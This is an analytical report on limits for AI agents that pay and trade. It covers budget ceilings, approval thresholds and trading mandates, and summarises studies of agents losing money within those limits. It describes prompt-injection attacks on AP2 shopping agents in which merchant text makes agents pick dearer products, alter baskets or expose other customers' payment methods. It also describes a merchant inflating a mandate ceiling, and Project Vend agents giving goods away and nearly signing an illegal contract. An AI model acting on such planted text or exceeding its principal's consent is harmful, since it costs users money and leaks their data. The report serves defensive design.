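| Budget ceiling | $5 per task, and $500 for all tasks in any 24 hours | An average task costs $1, and the shared ceiling limits a fault that affects every task |
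| Payment limit | 10 cents per query | This leaves room for expensive queries but blocks a $4 charge |
| Spending rate | A refilled allowance that holds 50 cents and gains 10 cents a minute | An agent needs 45 minutes to spend $5, but only five to spend the usual $1 |
| Action | Payment of an exact price for one query | The agent can't buy a subscription, prepay for credit or authorise an open-ended charge |
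| Payee | Three data suppliers, with wallet addresses from a trusted registry | A web page can't replace a supplier's address |
| Goods | Queries to databases on an approved list | A supplier may also sell products that the task doesn't need |
| Instrument, asset and account | Payment sessions in one stablecoin, drawing on a wallet that holds at most $500 | All payments draw on one small balance |
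| Purpose | The research question, which the company records but doesn't check before each payment | Asking a model about a one-cent query could cost more than the query |
| Time window | 60 minutes, or until the task ends if that is sooner | Finished tasks don't leave spending authority behind |
| Escalation | At $5 the agent stops and returns what it has found; at $460 of combined daily spending, the software alerts a person | Asking a person costs as much as another $5 of data, while $460 is well above a normal day |
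| Enforcement point | The wallet's payment service, with a shared record of spending | A separate count for each task couldn't enforce the $500 ceiling |
| At expiry | The service closes the session and releases reservations only for payments that have definitely failed | A delayed charge may still arrive |

This agent shouldn't ask for permission when it reaches its ceiling, because an employee's time to decide would cost $5 and the extra queries perhaps $2. Returning an incomplete answer is usually cheaper. If the agent often reaches its ceiling, the company can review a sample of those tasks and raise the ceiling for all of them.

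### Six limits on trading risk

A trading agent needs other limits, because it can lose money without making a payment. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes six:

- Order value limits the size of a single order, so it can catch an order with an extra zero.
- Position share limits how much of the account the agent may hold in one investment.
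- Gross exposure is the value of the shares the agent owns plus the value of those it has sold short.
- Net exposure is the value of the shares it owns minus the value of those it has sold short.
- Daily loss limits how far the account may fall in a day.
- Order count limits the number of orders in a stated period.

A limit on net exposure alone would be unsafe. An agent that owns $6,000 of shares and has sold short $4,000 of others has a gross exposure of $10,000 but a net exposure of only $2,000. Its gains and losses would largely cancel out if the whole market rose or fell, but it could lose on both sides if the shares it owns fell and those it sold short rose.

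Shajari's sample mandate covers three American technology shares. It allows orders of up to $30,000 and positions of up to 25 per cent, and requires a person's approval for orders above $20,000. It also caps daily losses at 3 per cent and gross exposure, apparently at the value of the account. The sample sets no limit on net exposure or the number of orders.

These numbers would work badly for the agent with $10,000. It couldn't afford a $20,000 order, so no order would ever need approval. A daily loss limit also lets losses compound. An agent that lost 3 per cent on each of 20 trading days would lose 46 per cent of the account without breaking the limit. The mandate below therefore adds a limit on total losses.

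| Field | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and agent | The account holder and one trading agent, which may not delegate | Every order comes from one program |
| Budget ceiling | $10,000 in a separate cash account, with no top-ups | This is the most the principal can lose if the agent can't borrow |
| Total loss | If the account falls below $8,500, the agent may only sell | Daily losses can add up |
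| Daily loss | After a $300 loss, the agent may only sell until the next trading day | The principal has time to see what went wrong |
| Order value | $1,000 | One mistaken purchase uses at most a tenth of the money |
| Position share | No purchase may take a holding above 20 per cent of the account | The collapse of one company would cost roughly $2,000 |
| Gross exposure | At most the value of the account | The agent can't trade with borrowed money |
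| Net exposure | Between zero and the value of the account | Without short sales, net exposure equals gross exposure |
| Order count | Ten purchase orders a day, with no limit on sales of shares it owns | This limits needless trading but never traps the agent in a position |
| Action | Buy, sell shares it owns and cancel orders | The agent can't sell short, withdraw money, or change its limits or password |
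| Assets | Ten named shares and funds, with no derivatives or leveraged funds | A leveraged fund would magnify losses even in a cash account |
| Payee, instrument and account | The broker, through a credential that works only for this account | Money from sales stays in the account |
| Purpose | Investment by the principal, with no check on each order | Nobody can tell from one order whether it is a good investment |
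| Time window | One month, during New York's main trading hours; purchases stop three trading days before sales | The agent can reduce its positions before its authority ends |
| Escalation | Adding an investment, or buying again after the account falls below $8,500 | Both change how much risk the principal has accepted |
| Enforcement point | The broker blocks borrowing and short sales, and a separate program checks the other limits | The broker may not offer every limit the principal wants |
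| At expiry | The separate program cancels open orders, and a named person takes over any remaining shares | An old order could otherwise go through weeks later |

The loss limits are weaker than the budget ceiling. If the account falls from $9,000 to $7,000 overnight on bad news, the program can block purchases the next morning but can't recover the $2,000. The principal should still assume that all $10,000 could be lost. Limits on one account also can't prevent a wider fall in prices if many agents sell at once.

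Even with these limits, the agent could buy up to $200,000 of shares over 20 trading days by repeatedly selling and rebuying. If each round trip costs 0.1 per cent, this would cost the principal $200. A principal who wants a long-term investor could allow one purchase a day instead of ten.

### Six accounts that lost money within their limits

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models real money to trade under similar limits on Kalshi, an exchange where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Each model had an isolated $10,000 account and could not borrow, add money or transfer funds to another account. It could pay at most 15 per cent of its account's value for its holdings in any one market. The software also rejected trades the model couldn't afford once fees were included.

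All six accounts lost between 16.0 and 30.8 per cent over 57 days from January to March 2026. The middle two columns of the table show returns for the two parts of this period, and the returns for the later part were calculated from the preprint's figures.

| Model | Return, first 34 days | Return, last 23 days | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | $8,398 |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −4.4% | −16.3% | $7,999 |
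| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | $7,950 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | $7,409 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | −25.3% | −7.0% | $6,950 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | $6,925 |

The six models lost about $14,400 of their combined $60,000. A 15 per cent limit per market doesn't prevent such losses, because an agent can lose repeatedly in different markets. An agent that staked 15 per cent of its remaining money in each of four markets in turn, and lost every stake, would lose 48 per cent of its account. Zhang and colleagues list no limit on total losses among their safeguards. A rule that blocked purchases once an account fell below $8,500 would have applied to all six.

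Every model in these results traded under the same 15 per cent cap, so we can't tell whether a tighter one would have reduced the losses. The results also don't show whether the software enforced the cap. To test that, someone would have to request a 16 per cent position and check that the order failed. The choice of exchange also seems to have mattered. Over the same four weeks, the same models lost an average of 22.6 per cent on Kalshi and 1.1 per cent on a rival exchange, Polymarket, where the limit was also 15 per cent. But on Polymarket they could search for their own markets, and one of them made no trades.

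### When to ask a person

An approval threshold allows a principal to set a higher ceiling without letting the agent spend all of it alone. Reviewing a payment is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

chance that the payment is bad × chance that the reviewer catches it × amount > cost of the review

If 1 per cent of payments are bad, a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those, and each review costs $5, the threshold should be $625. If only 0.1 per cent are bad, it should be $6,250. The threshold needs to apply to the combined value of related payments. Otherwise, under Shajari's $20,000 threshold, an agent could buy $30,000 of one company's shares without approval by placing two $15,000 orders.

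The calculation also depends on how carefully people review. If a tired reviewer catches only 10 per cent of bad payments, reviewing payments below $5,000 is no longer worth the cost in the 1 per cent case. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined ask for approval during a task, and warn that one coding task can produce dozens of requests. They cite research in which people clicked through more than 90 per cent of browser security warnings without reading them. That figure is second-hand and doesn't concern payments. People may take more care with payments because they can see an amount and a payee, but the figure is still a good reason to avoid frequent requests.

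A tight ceiling can make approvals less reliable by creating too many requests. If the company in the sizing example ran 400 purchasing tasks a day, a $40 ceiling would produce 40 requests and a $90 ceiling would produce four. If employees' time costs $50 an hour, each $5 review takes six minutes, so the 40 requests would take four hours a day to review. Someone with that many requests may start approving them without checking them, which removes part of the protection the low ceiling was meant to provide. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, also warns that human oversight can become saturated.

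Some evidence also supports keeping people involved. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can resolve certain ambiguous requests, because only the user has the missing information. They cite a study in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74 per cent. They also note that none of the 21 products relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, but that may show only that approval screens are easy to build, or that companies want users to accept responsibility. The evidence on clarification is stronger, and it supports asking about preferences, such as whether the traveller wants insurance, more than asking someone to confirm every routine charge.

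### Widening authority after good results

If an agent has completed hundreds of tasks without trouble, the principal may reasonably want to raise its ceiling. In the sizing example, the $90 ceiling is better once the chance of misuse is below 0.9 per cent. It would take about 330 tasks without misuse to show this at 95 per cent confidence, and about 3,000 to show that the chance is below 0.1 per cent.

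These figures are reliable only if future tasks resemble past ones. An agent that has bought office supplies safely from one seller may still fail on unfamiliar websites. A dishonest seller could also behave well until the ceiling rises. If the developer replaces the model, the old model's record may be a poor guide to how the new one behaves.

Profit is an even less reliable reason to widen a trading agent's authority. In *Prediction Arena*, the Grok 4.20 account reached $11,554 on 6 February, a gain of 15.5 per cent, then fell to $7,999 by 9 March. A principal who had added $10,000 at the peak would have lost about $3,080 of it if the agent had traded the new money equally badly. Of the six accounts, the three that did best in the first 34 days lost an average of 15.3 per cent in the last 23, while the other three lost an average of 7.4 per cent. Six accounts over one short period are too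 little evidence to conclude that good results predict bad ones, but they don't support giving an agent more money because of early success.

Shajari proposes that an agent's authority should rise and fall with the evidence for it, but never exceed a maximum set by the principal. Suppose a trading agent has passed tests in calm markets with a particular model. If the market becomes turbulent or the developer changes the model, those tests no longer apply. Under one of the sample rules, the agent could then only propose orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. It could regain its earlier authority when the evidence applied again. The enforcement point would also reject any order it had approved before the limits changed, unless the order passed a new check.

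In tests with a simulated broker, Shajari's software reduced an agent's authority and later restored it. The tests did not show authority growing step by step as an agent built up a good record. Shajari wrote both the system and the tests and has patent applications pending on related ideas.

A principal can widen an agent's authority more safely by giving each increase an expiry date, which an "always allow" button lacks. For example, the company could raise its ceiling from $40 to $90 for 30 days, after which it would return to $40 unless someone renewed the increase.

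### What regulators ask for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, added AI agents as a topic in its 2026 oversight report, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the report's section on generative AI, *GenAI*, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". It suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require human oversight, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does.

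FINRA presents these as things firms "may wish to consider" and gives no figures for spending ceilings, approval thresholds or time windows. But its existing rules still apply, including one that requires each firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business. The SEC's market access rule also covers orders that an AI agent places.

In January 2026, FINRA published a further discussion of agents and asked firms how they were using them, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). Law firm Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) reports FINRA's warning that agents may exceed their authority if firms don't clearly define and enforce boundaries and approval mechanisms. The US Treasury has since worked with industry on a framework for managing AI risk in financial services, according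 to Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026). The framework adapts a more general one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

FINRA advises brokers who use generative AI to record which model version was in use and when, and this practice is useful for any principal. If a principal wants to raise a ceiling after 330 clean tasks, the record shows how many of them the current model completed. Because the guidance is for brokers, it doesn't cover how much someone with a $10,000 account should let an agent trade.

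## Payments that satisfy every limit and are still wrong

An in-limit loss is harm from a transaction that satisfies every limit of the mandate. An agent can buy a ticket from a permitted airline, for less than the ceiling and before the Friday deadline, and still waste the principal's money. Better enforcement doesn't prevent these losses, because the enforcement point is working correctly when it approves the payment.

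An agent could pay $1,800 for a flight under the Tokyo mandate for two reasons. It might have searched properly and found that this was the cheapest suitable fare. Or the same airline might have had an equivalent seat for $1,200, but text on a web page convinced the agent that the seat wasn't available.

| Field | Sound purchase | Misled purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Airline A | Airline A |
| Amount | $1,800 | $1,800 |
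| Goods | Return ticket to Tokyo in the principal's name, on the stated dates | The same |
| Instrument and account | Virtual card on the prepaid account | The same |
| Time | Wednesday, 3 p.m. | Wednesday, 3 p.m. |
| Cheapest suitable fare (the check doesn't read this) | $1,800 | $1,200 |

The misled purchase costs the principal $600, but no check that reads only the first five rows can distinguish it from the good purchase. If two payments match in every field a check reads, the check must accept both or reject both. Lowering the ceiling to $1,500 would prevent the loss, but it would also leave the traveller in the other case without a ticket. Using a model as the check doesn't help if it reads the same fields. Its answers may vary between runs, but it will approve the two payments equally often.

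A check that uses more fields can distinguish these two payments. If the enforcement point also received the lowest fare from an independent search, it could flag the $1,800 purchase. But someone would have to supply that fare reliably and decide which tickets count as equivalent, since a $1,200 ticket with an 11-hour stop in Seoul may not suit this traveller. Another pair of payments will differ in a way the fare doesn't show, such as whether the client has cancelled the meeting by phone. Each new field reduces the number of losses from payments within the limits, but the record will always omit some differences.

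### Misleading an agent without breaking its mandate

AP2's mandates tie each payment to a basket the merchant has signed. But the agent chooses the basket after reading text merchants wrote, and nothing in a signed basket shows why the agent chose it.

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this on the first version of AP2. They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. In ten ordinary runs, it never put an irrelevant product first. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten runs. In six of those runs, the choice clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a particular brand. In ten further runs, a malicious user tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' data and succeeded twice. The mandates stayed cryptographically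 valid throughout.

This was a small study, with one task, one model and attacks written by hand. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 3 to 56 per cent. Debi and colleagues also measured rankings, not completed payments, and in their version of AP2 the user still had to approve the basket.

In a larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested three attacks on Google's unmodified sample software for AP2 version 0.2. All three work through text that a dishonest merchant supplies with its products.

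| Attack | What the agent does | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Looks up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
| Branded Whisper | Fills a basket that doesn't match the listing, for example with an extra item or a changed price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| Selection Whisper | Recommends the dearer of two genuine products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

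The Selection Whisper attack corresponds to the misled Tokyo purchase. The merchant does sell the more expensive product at the listed price, so the basket is accurate. Developers train models to ignore commands in web pages, but the misleading text contains no command, only a false statement of fact, for instance about what is in stock.

The three success rates are hard to compare because Selection Whisper's comes from a newer model. It succeeded only 23.3 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model used to test the other two attacks. Louck and colleagues also reworded those two attacks over three rounds, which raised Vault Whisper's success rate from 32 to 90 per cent and Branded Whisper's from 14 to 56 per cent with no change to the model. The results therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve, but give little indication of how often ordinary sales talk misleads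 an agent.

A more capable model didn't reliably help. Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models in the study, including 67.1 per cent of the time on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It succeeded 61.9 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro once a length limit was raised. The lower limit had cut off the model's replies before they named the product, which made it appear completely resistant. The attack succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often responded by checking availability with the merchant or suggesting a third product. A model can therefore learn to verify a seller's claims, but a principal has no easy way to find out whether a particular model does.

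Louck and colleagues tried the same kind of claim on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the claim into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the claim from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It never recommended the more expensive product in 12 trials with a page that left the claim out. The samples were small, and the assistant only gave advice. But the claim changed the assistant's recommendation when it came from a fetched page, and a shopping agent gets most of its information that way.

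### Checks that read more

Louck and colleagues also built a defence, called A-VIP, that gives the payment system more to compare. It has three parts:

1. The system works out the customer's identity from the login session, so the agent can't request another customer's payment methods.
2. When the agent views a listing, the software records each product's identifier, price and currency. It later rejects a basket if an item or price doesn't match this record, if the quantity exceeds the user's request, if the total is wrong, or if the money would go to a different merchant.
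3. If the basket contains a product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting the user's stated requirements, the software asks the user to confirm.

In the tests, comparing each basket with the recorded listing caught all seven kinds of alteration and refused no legitimate baskets. But it also accepted all 68 baskets that resulted from successful Selection Whisper attacks. These illustrate the indistinguishability argument, since each contained a listed product at its listed price.

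The request for confirmation covered all 68, because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. But the rule doesn't require confirmation when the user has stated a budget, since it treats the budget as permission to spend up to that amount. In a test of 24 harmless requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it triggered a confirmation request for all 16 without a budget and none of the eight with one.

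As Louck and colleagues describe the rule, stating a budget must weaken the protection against manipulated purchases below that budget, although they conclude that it only removes unnecessary questions. The Tokyo mandate has a $2,000 budget, so the agent could pay $1,800 instead of $1,200 without anyone asking the traveller. A ceiling is the most a principal will pay if necessary and shouldn't count as consent to pay that much when a cheaper ticket would do. The traveller could set a separate threshold, such as a question whenever the agent is about to pay $100 more than the lowest suitable fare. Even this rule fails if a dishonest seller removes the cheaper product from its listing, unless the software compares other sellers.

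*DelegateGuard* uses the same argument to prove a result about information leaks. Its Proposition 1 covers monitors that check who is acting, for what purpose, with which category of data, by what operation, to which destination and under whose grant, but not what a message contains or how much it sends. Suppose such a monitor lets an agent post public comments on a piece of software. A comment containing a secret is identical to a harmless one in everything the monitor checks, so the monitor must permit the leak too.

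In the preprint's simulated office tasks, an agent leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it. All nine leaks were in code reviews, the only task whose permitted destination was public. To close this gap, *DelegateGuard* proposes future work combining declassification, in which a trusted person or rule explicitly approves the release of particular data, with a monitor that reads each message's contents. In a separate test of 26 attacks, a simple content monitor stopped every leak but also blocked four of five harmless tasks, because it refused any message containing the protected data, even one to the user who had asked for that data.

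The proposition doesn't fully apply to payments, because it assumes that the monitor ignores quantity, and a budget ceiling measures quantity. A payment system may be unable to tell a wasteful purchase from a sensible one, but it can still limit how much the wasteful one costs.

### Why a monitor can't finish the task

Even a check that stopped every bad payment could not ensure that the traveller gets a ticket. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that some bad thing never happens.

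A monitor can observe what a program has done so far, but not what it will do next, so it can enforce a rule only by blocking a step that would break the rule beyond repair. It can enforce "Never spend more than $2,000" by blocking the payment that would take the total to $2,001. It can't enforce "Buy the traveller a ticket" this way, because an agent that has no ticket on Monday may still buy one on Tuesday. The monitor therefore never has grounds to halt the agent, and halting it would guarantee that it bought nothing.

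A deadline changes this only slightly. Schneider notes that a rule against denying a resource forever becomes a safety property only once it sets a maximum waiting time. Likewise, "buy a ticket by Friday at 6 p.m." has a definite moment of failure, but halting the agent at that moment can't produce a ticket. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by distinguishing actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

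Schneider also points out that a monitor can always enforce a rule by applying a stricter one, up to forbidding everything. A payment service that refused every request would never exceed a spending limit, so a principal who judges a system only by the bad payments it stops will overrate one that rarely lets the agent buy anything. In two of Voroshilov's simulated runs, for example, no improper emails were sent, but no clients were reached either.

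In one of Schneider's examples, from online commerce, a principal might want a rule against paying for a service that the seller never provides. Once the seller has the money, the monitor can only wait, because the seller might still deliver later. A marketplace can avoid this problem by holding the money until delivery. The rule then forbids releasing the money too early, which a monitor can stop, although the marketplace still can't make the seller deliver.

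Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied more powerful monitors, which can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. They proved that these monitors can enforce every safety property and also some liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. For the Tokyo trip, a backup program could buy the cheapest suitable ticket on Thursday evening if the agent had bought nothing. This would help if the agent had got stuck, but not if the flights were full. The backup program would also spend the principal's money, so it would need its own limits and could still lose money while staying within them.

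### A shop that lost money on ordinary business

An agent can also waste money without being attacked. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesalers. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero.

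According to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*, the shop started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Anthropic shows the shop's value only in a chart, so this second-hand figure is approximate. The biggest drop came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost. It often quoted prices without research. Customers also talked it into discounts, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. It offered staff a 25 per cent discount even though nearly all its customers were staff. When an employee questioned this, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

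The employees were deliberately testing Claudius, so some of these losses came from people trying to exploit it. But Anthropic doesn't report that anyone tricked it into quoting prices without checking its costs. It also missed easy profits. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

A purchasing mandate would have done little to prevent either mistake. Customers wanted the cubes, and the shop could afford them. The loss came later, when Claudius set the selling price. A separate rule against selling below cost would have caught this, because software can compare two recorded prices. The soft drink mistake is harder to catch, because Claudius lost the profit by doing nothing, and a payment check runs only when the agent tries to pay.

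In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models, showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and told it to research prices and delivery times before answering requests. Loss-making weeks became rare, but Anthropic made many changes over the same period, so we can't tell how much each one helped. Anthropic considers the requirement to follow procedures one of the most effective.

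Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, to press Claudius to perform better and to curb its discounts and giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. This is a reason to be cautious about using one AI agent to judge another's payments, especially when both run on the same model.

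The agents also nearly agreed to an illegal contract. An employee proposed fixing the price of onions for January, and the chief executive suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The shop would pay the difference if the market price rose and receive it if the price fell. A 1958 law bans onion futures contracts in the United States, and the agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about it. Signing the contract would have involved no payment, so a check on payments would not have stopped it, but the shop would have owed $400 if onions had risen to $1.65 a pound.

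Anthropic doesn't give a total profit or loss for the second phase, and Claudius still needed a person to check its purchases. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal later tested both versions of the shop in their newsroom and found ways to get free goods. Other agents, including the six that traded in *Prediction Arena*, have lost much more through their own decisions.

### Purchases that add up to dependence

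Sometimes each purchase is sensible but the purchases together cause harm. The company that runs 400 research tasks a day might need 100 database queries for each task. Two of its three permitted suppliers charge one cent a query, and supplier A charges 0.9 cents. The agents always choose the cheapest, so they buy everything from A and save the company $40 a day, or $14,600 a year.

By the end of the year, the company has built its reports around A's data and let its arrangements with the other two suppliers lapse. A then raises its price to 1.5 cents a query. This is still well below the mandate's limit of 10 cents, but the company's 40,000 daily queries now cost $600, which exceeds its shared ceiling of $500 a day. The company must either do less research or raise the ceiling. If switching to another supplier takes 60 days, the company pays $12,000 more over that time than it would have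 at one cent a query, which cancels most of the year's savings.

No single query was a mistake, and the agents followed the mandate throughout. A person might have noticed the company's growing reliance on A, but each agent existed for only one 60-minute task and couldn't detect a pattern that took a year to develop.

Software can detect part of this pattern if it keeps a record across mandates. The company could limit each supplier to 60 per cent of the company's monthly queries, much as a trading mandate limits how much of the account the agent holds in one share. This would reduce the daily saving from $40 to $24, so the company would in effect pay $16 a day to keep an alternative available. But the limit wouldn't help if two of the suppliers had the same owner. The payment record also can't show that employees have forgotten how to use the other databases.

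### When the ceiling still caps the loss

Supporters of bounded mandates reasonably reply that the ceiling still limits the damage. AP2's security document assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection and relies on the mandate's limits to ensure that "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded" (quoted by Louck and colleagues).

The reply works well for the Tokyo ticket. The principal's loss is the price minus the value of what the agent buys. The principal loses at most $800 if the agent buys a seat worth $1,200, and at most $2,000 if the ticket is worthless. Either way, the other $16,000 in the principal's account is safe.

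Louck and colleagues applied AP2's own checks to baskets from 27 models and found that limits stopped many manipulated purchases when somebody had filled them in. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 attempts to redirect a payment. A ceiling equal to the requested price of $349 rejected all 534 baskets in which the merchant had raised the price to $401.35. But it accepted all 597 baskets with an unrequested extra item, because the total hadn't changed. A $500 ceiling would have accepted the $401.35 purchases too. A principal who doesn't know the right price in advance has to set the ceiling higher than necessary, and a dishonest seller can then raise the price without exceeding it.

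The ceiling also has to come from the principal, because an attacker can raise it before anybody signs, as Aviv and colleagues show. In their demonstration, a user asks for one camera costing at most $50. A second agent within the shopping agent compares proposed mandates with the request, but a software update has made this second agent accept exceptions that seem justified. The merchant claims that the purchase may need a limit of up to $80 and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The shopping agent therefore drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no list of payees. The user sees the merchant's explanation but no warning, and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and the payment satisfies the signed mandate.

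The ceiling capped the loss here, but at 60 per cent more than the user had agreed to spend. Aviv and colleagues recommend that fixed code, not a model, should compare the ceiling with the user's request. The approval screen should also show the exact maximum and flag when payees are unrestricted. Under these rules, a merchant's explanation could not raise the Tokyo ceiling above $2,000.

This demonstration is one of five in a broader study of AP2 version 0.2. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol and scored each from 0 to 10. They averaged a standard severity rating for software weaknesses with a rating of ten features specific to AI agents, then reduced the result by 3 per cent because nobody had yet seen these attacks in real use. Eight threats scored at least 7, which counts as high, in at least one type of deployment. Not all eight cause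 losses from payments that stay within the limits; one, for example, is a payment platform's failure to keep its customers' data separate.

The five demonstrations cover all eight high-scoring threats. They show that the attacks are possible on a testbed that Aviv and colleagues built, but not how often they would succeed against a real payment company. The scores are for an operator with no defences, and some are close to the boundary between medium and high. Misleading an agent before it drafts a mandate scores 7.2, but it would have scored 6.9, which is medium, if the researchers had rated one of the ten features half a point lower.

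A payment can also satisfy every limit because none was set. One of AP2's two sample shopping agents creates mandates with no limits, and AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as having no violations. The agent is designed for purchases that the user confirms in person, so the user's approval is the only protection. A developer who reuses this sample for unattended purchases would have to add the limits. A budget ceiling must also count future obligations as well as cash, or an agreement like the onion contract can create a debt that the ceiling doesn't cover.

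Each ceiling covers only one mandate, so small losses can accumulate. If a company books 40 trips to Tokyo a year and pays $1,800 each time when similar tickets cost $1,200, it loses $24,000 without exceeding the $2,000 ceiling on any ticket. A shared ceiling of $80,000 wouldn't stop this either, because the company would spend only $72,000. The company can detect the problem by comparing its fares with what other travellers paid. One $1,800 ticket may be reasonable, but overpaying by an average of $600 over 40 trips is good evidence that something is misleading the agent.

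Finally, the ceiling limits what the agent spends, but not what the principal loses if the task fails. If a false claim convinces the agent that every flight is full, the agent spends nothing and stays within every limit. The traveller then misses the meeting, which could easily cost more than $2,000.

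## Losses to others, and who bears them

A budget ceiling limits what the principal can lose, but it doesn't limit what the agent's payments and trades cost other people.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a trading agent with a $2,000 limit, and every agent has put the full amount into the same small digital token. The token trades at $10, and people buy about $400,000 of it on a normal day. One morning, all the agents read the same alarming story and place sell orders totaling $2 million, equal to five days' normal buying. The price falls to $7.

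Somebody else owns 10,000 of these tokens, which were worth $100,000, and has borrowed $75,000 against them. The tokens are now worth $70,000, so the lender sells them. The owner loses their whole $25,000 stake and still owes the lender $5,000. Yet every agent kept to its mandate, and no principal lost more than $2,000. Some of the damage is a transfer from the owner to anyone who buys at $7, who will profit if the price recovers.

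### What limits on single agents can't do

Mao and colleagues call this adversarial herding when someone triggers it deliberately, for example by planting false news. They argue, but don't test, that "per-agent authorization controls cannot prevent it", because each agent can stay within its authority while the agents together cause harm.

The logic is mostly sound, because a check on one agent's order uses the same information whether that agent is the only seller or one of 1,000. Smaller limits would still help, since 1,000 agents limited to $200 each could sell at most $200,000 in total. But no mandate limits how many other mandates exist. A rule based on market activity has the same weakness. If each agent may sell at most 1 per cent of the past hour's trading volume, 1,000 agents can together offer ten times that volume.

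The danger depends on how alike the agents are. If each of the 1,000 agents tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell $2,000 of the token, most orders would cancel out, and the typical imbalance would be about $63,000. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for what happens when agents' choices are correlated. If N agents each have variance σ² and their average correlation is ρ, the variance of their average action is:

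(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. With a correlation of only 0.1, the typical imbalance among the 1,000 agents rises from $63,000 to about $635,000.

Limits meant to protect principals can also make many agents act at the same time. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, warns that many agents could hit their stop-loss levels at once and sell into a falling market. The trading mandate proposed earlier doesn't force sales, but it blocks purchases after a $300 daily loss. If 1,000 accounts used the same rule, they could all stop buying on the same afternoon. Mandates that all expire on Friday could also cause a rush of sales that day. A company that issues many mandates can reduce this risk by staggering their expiry times and loss thresholds.

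### Evidence of herding

In the most direct test, a set of simulations, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a market and asked each how it would trade. They removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. Their figures imply an average correlation of about 0.5 between models. The correlation was higher between more capable models, while models from the same developer were not clearly more alike than models from different developers. However, the seven models yield only 21 overlapping pairs, and none of the models was among the strongest available by late 2026.

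Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders placed random orders, while the others were copies of one language model that received an estimate of the true value. As copies replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. Acting alike was useful here because the agents had good information.

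The result reversed when every agent received eight comments per round falsely claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The average pricing error in a market of only language models was then five to seven times that in a market of random traders. Depending on the model, 42 to 68 per cent of orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

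This test was harsh because the comments were unanimous, appeared in every round, and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. The market also had no informed traders who could profit by buying the underpriced asset. The experiment shows that a shared falsehood can make helpful agreement harmful, but not how far prices would move in a real market.

Other work also finds that language models behave alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. If the ten were equally accurate, their errors had a correlation of about 0.7. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models in a classic laboratory market where human traders often produce price bubbles, even though they know what the asset is worth. The models varied less in their strategies than people do, but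 they didn't reliably produce large bubbles. Similar traders can therefore make a market calmer, at least when they know the asset's true value.

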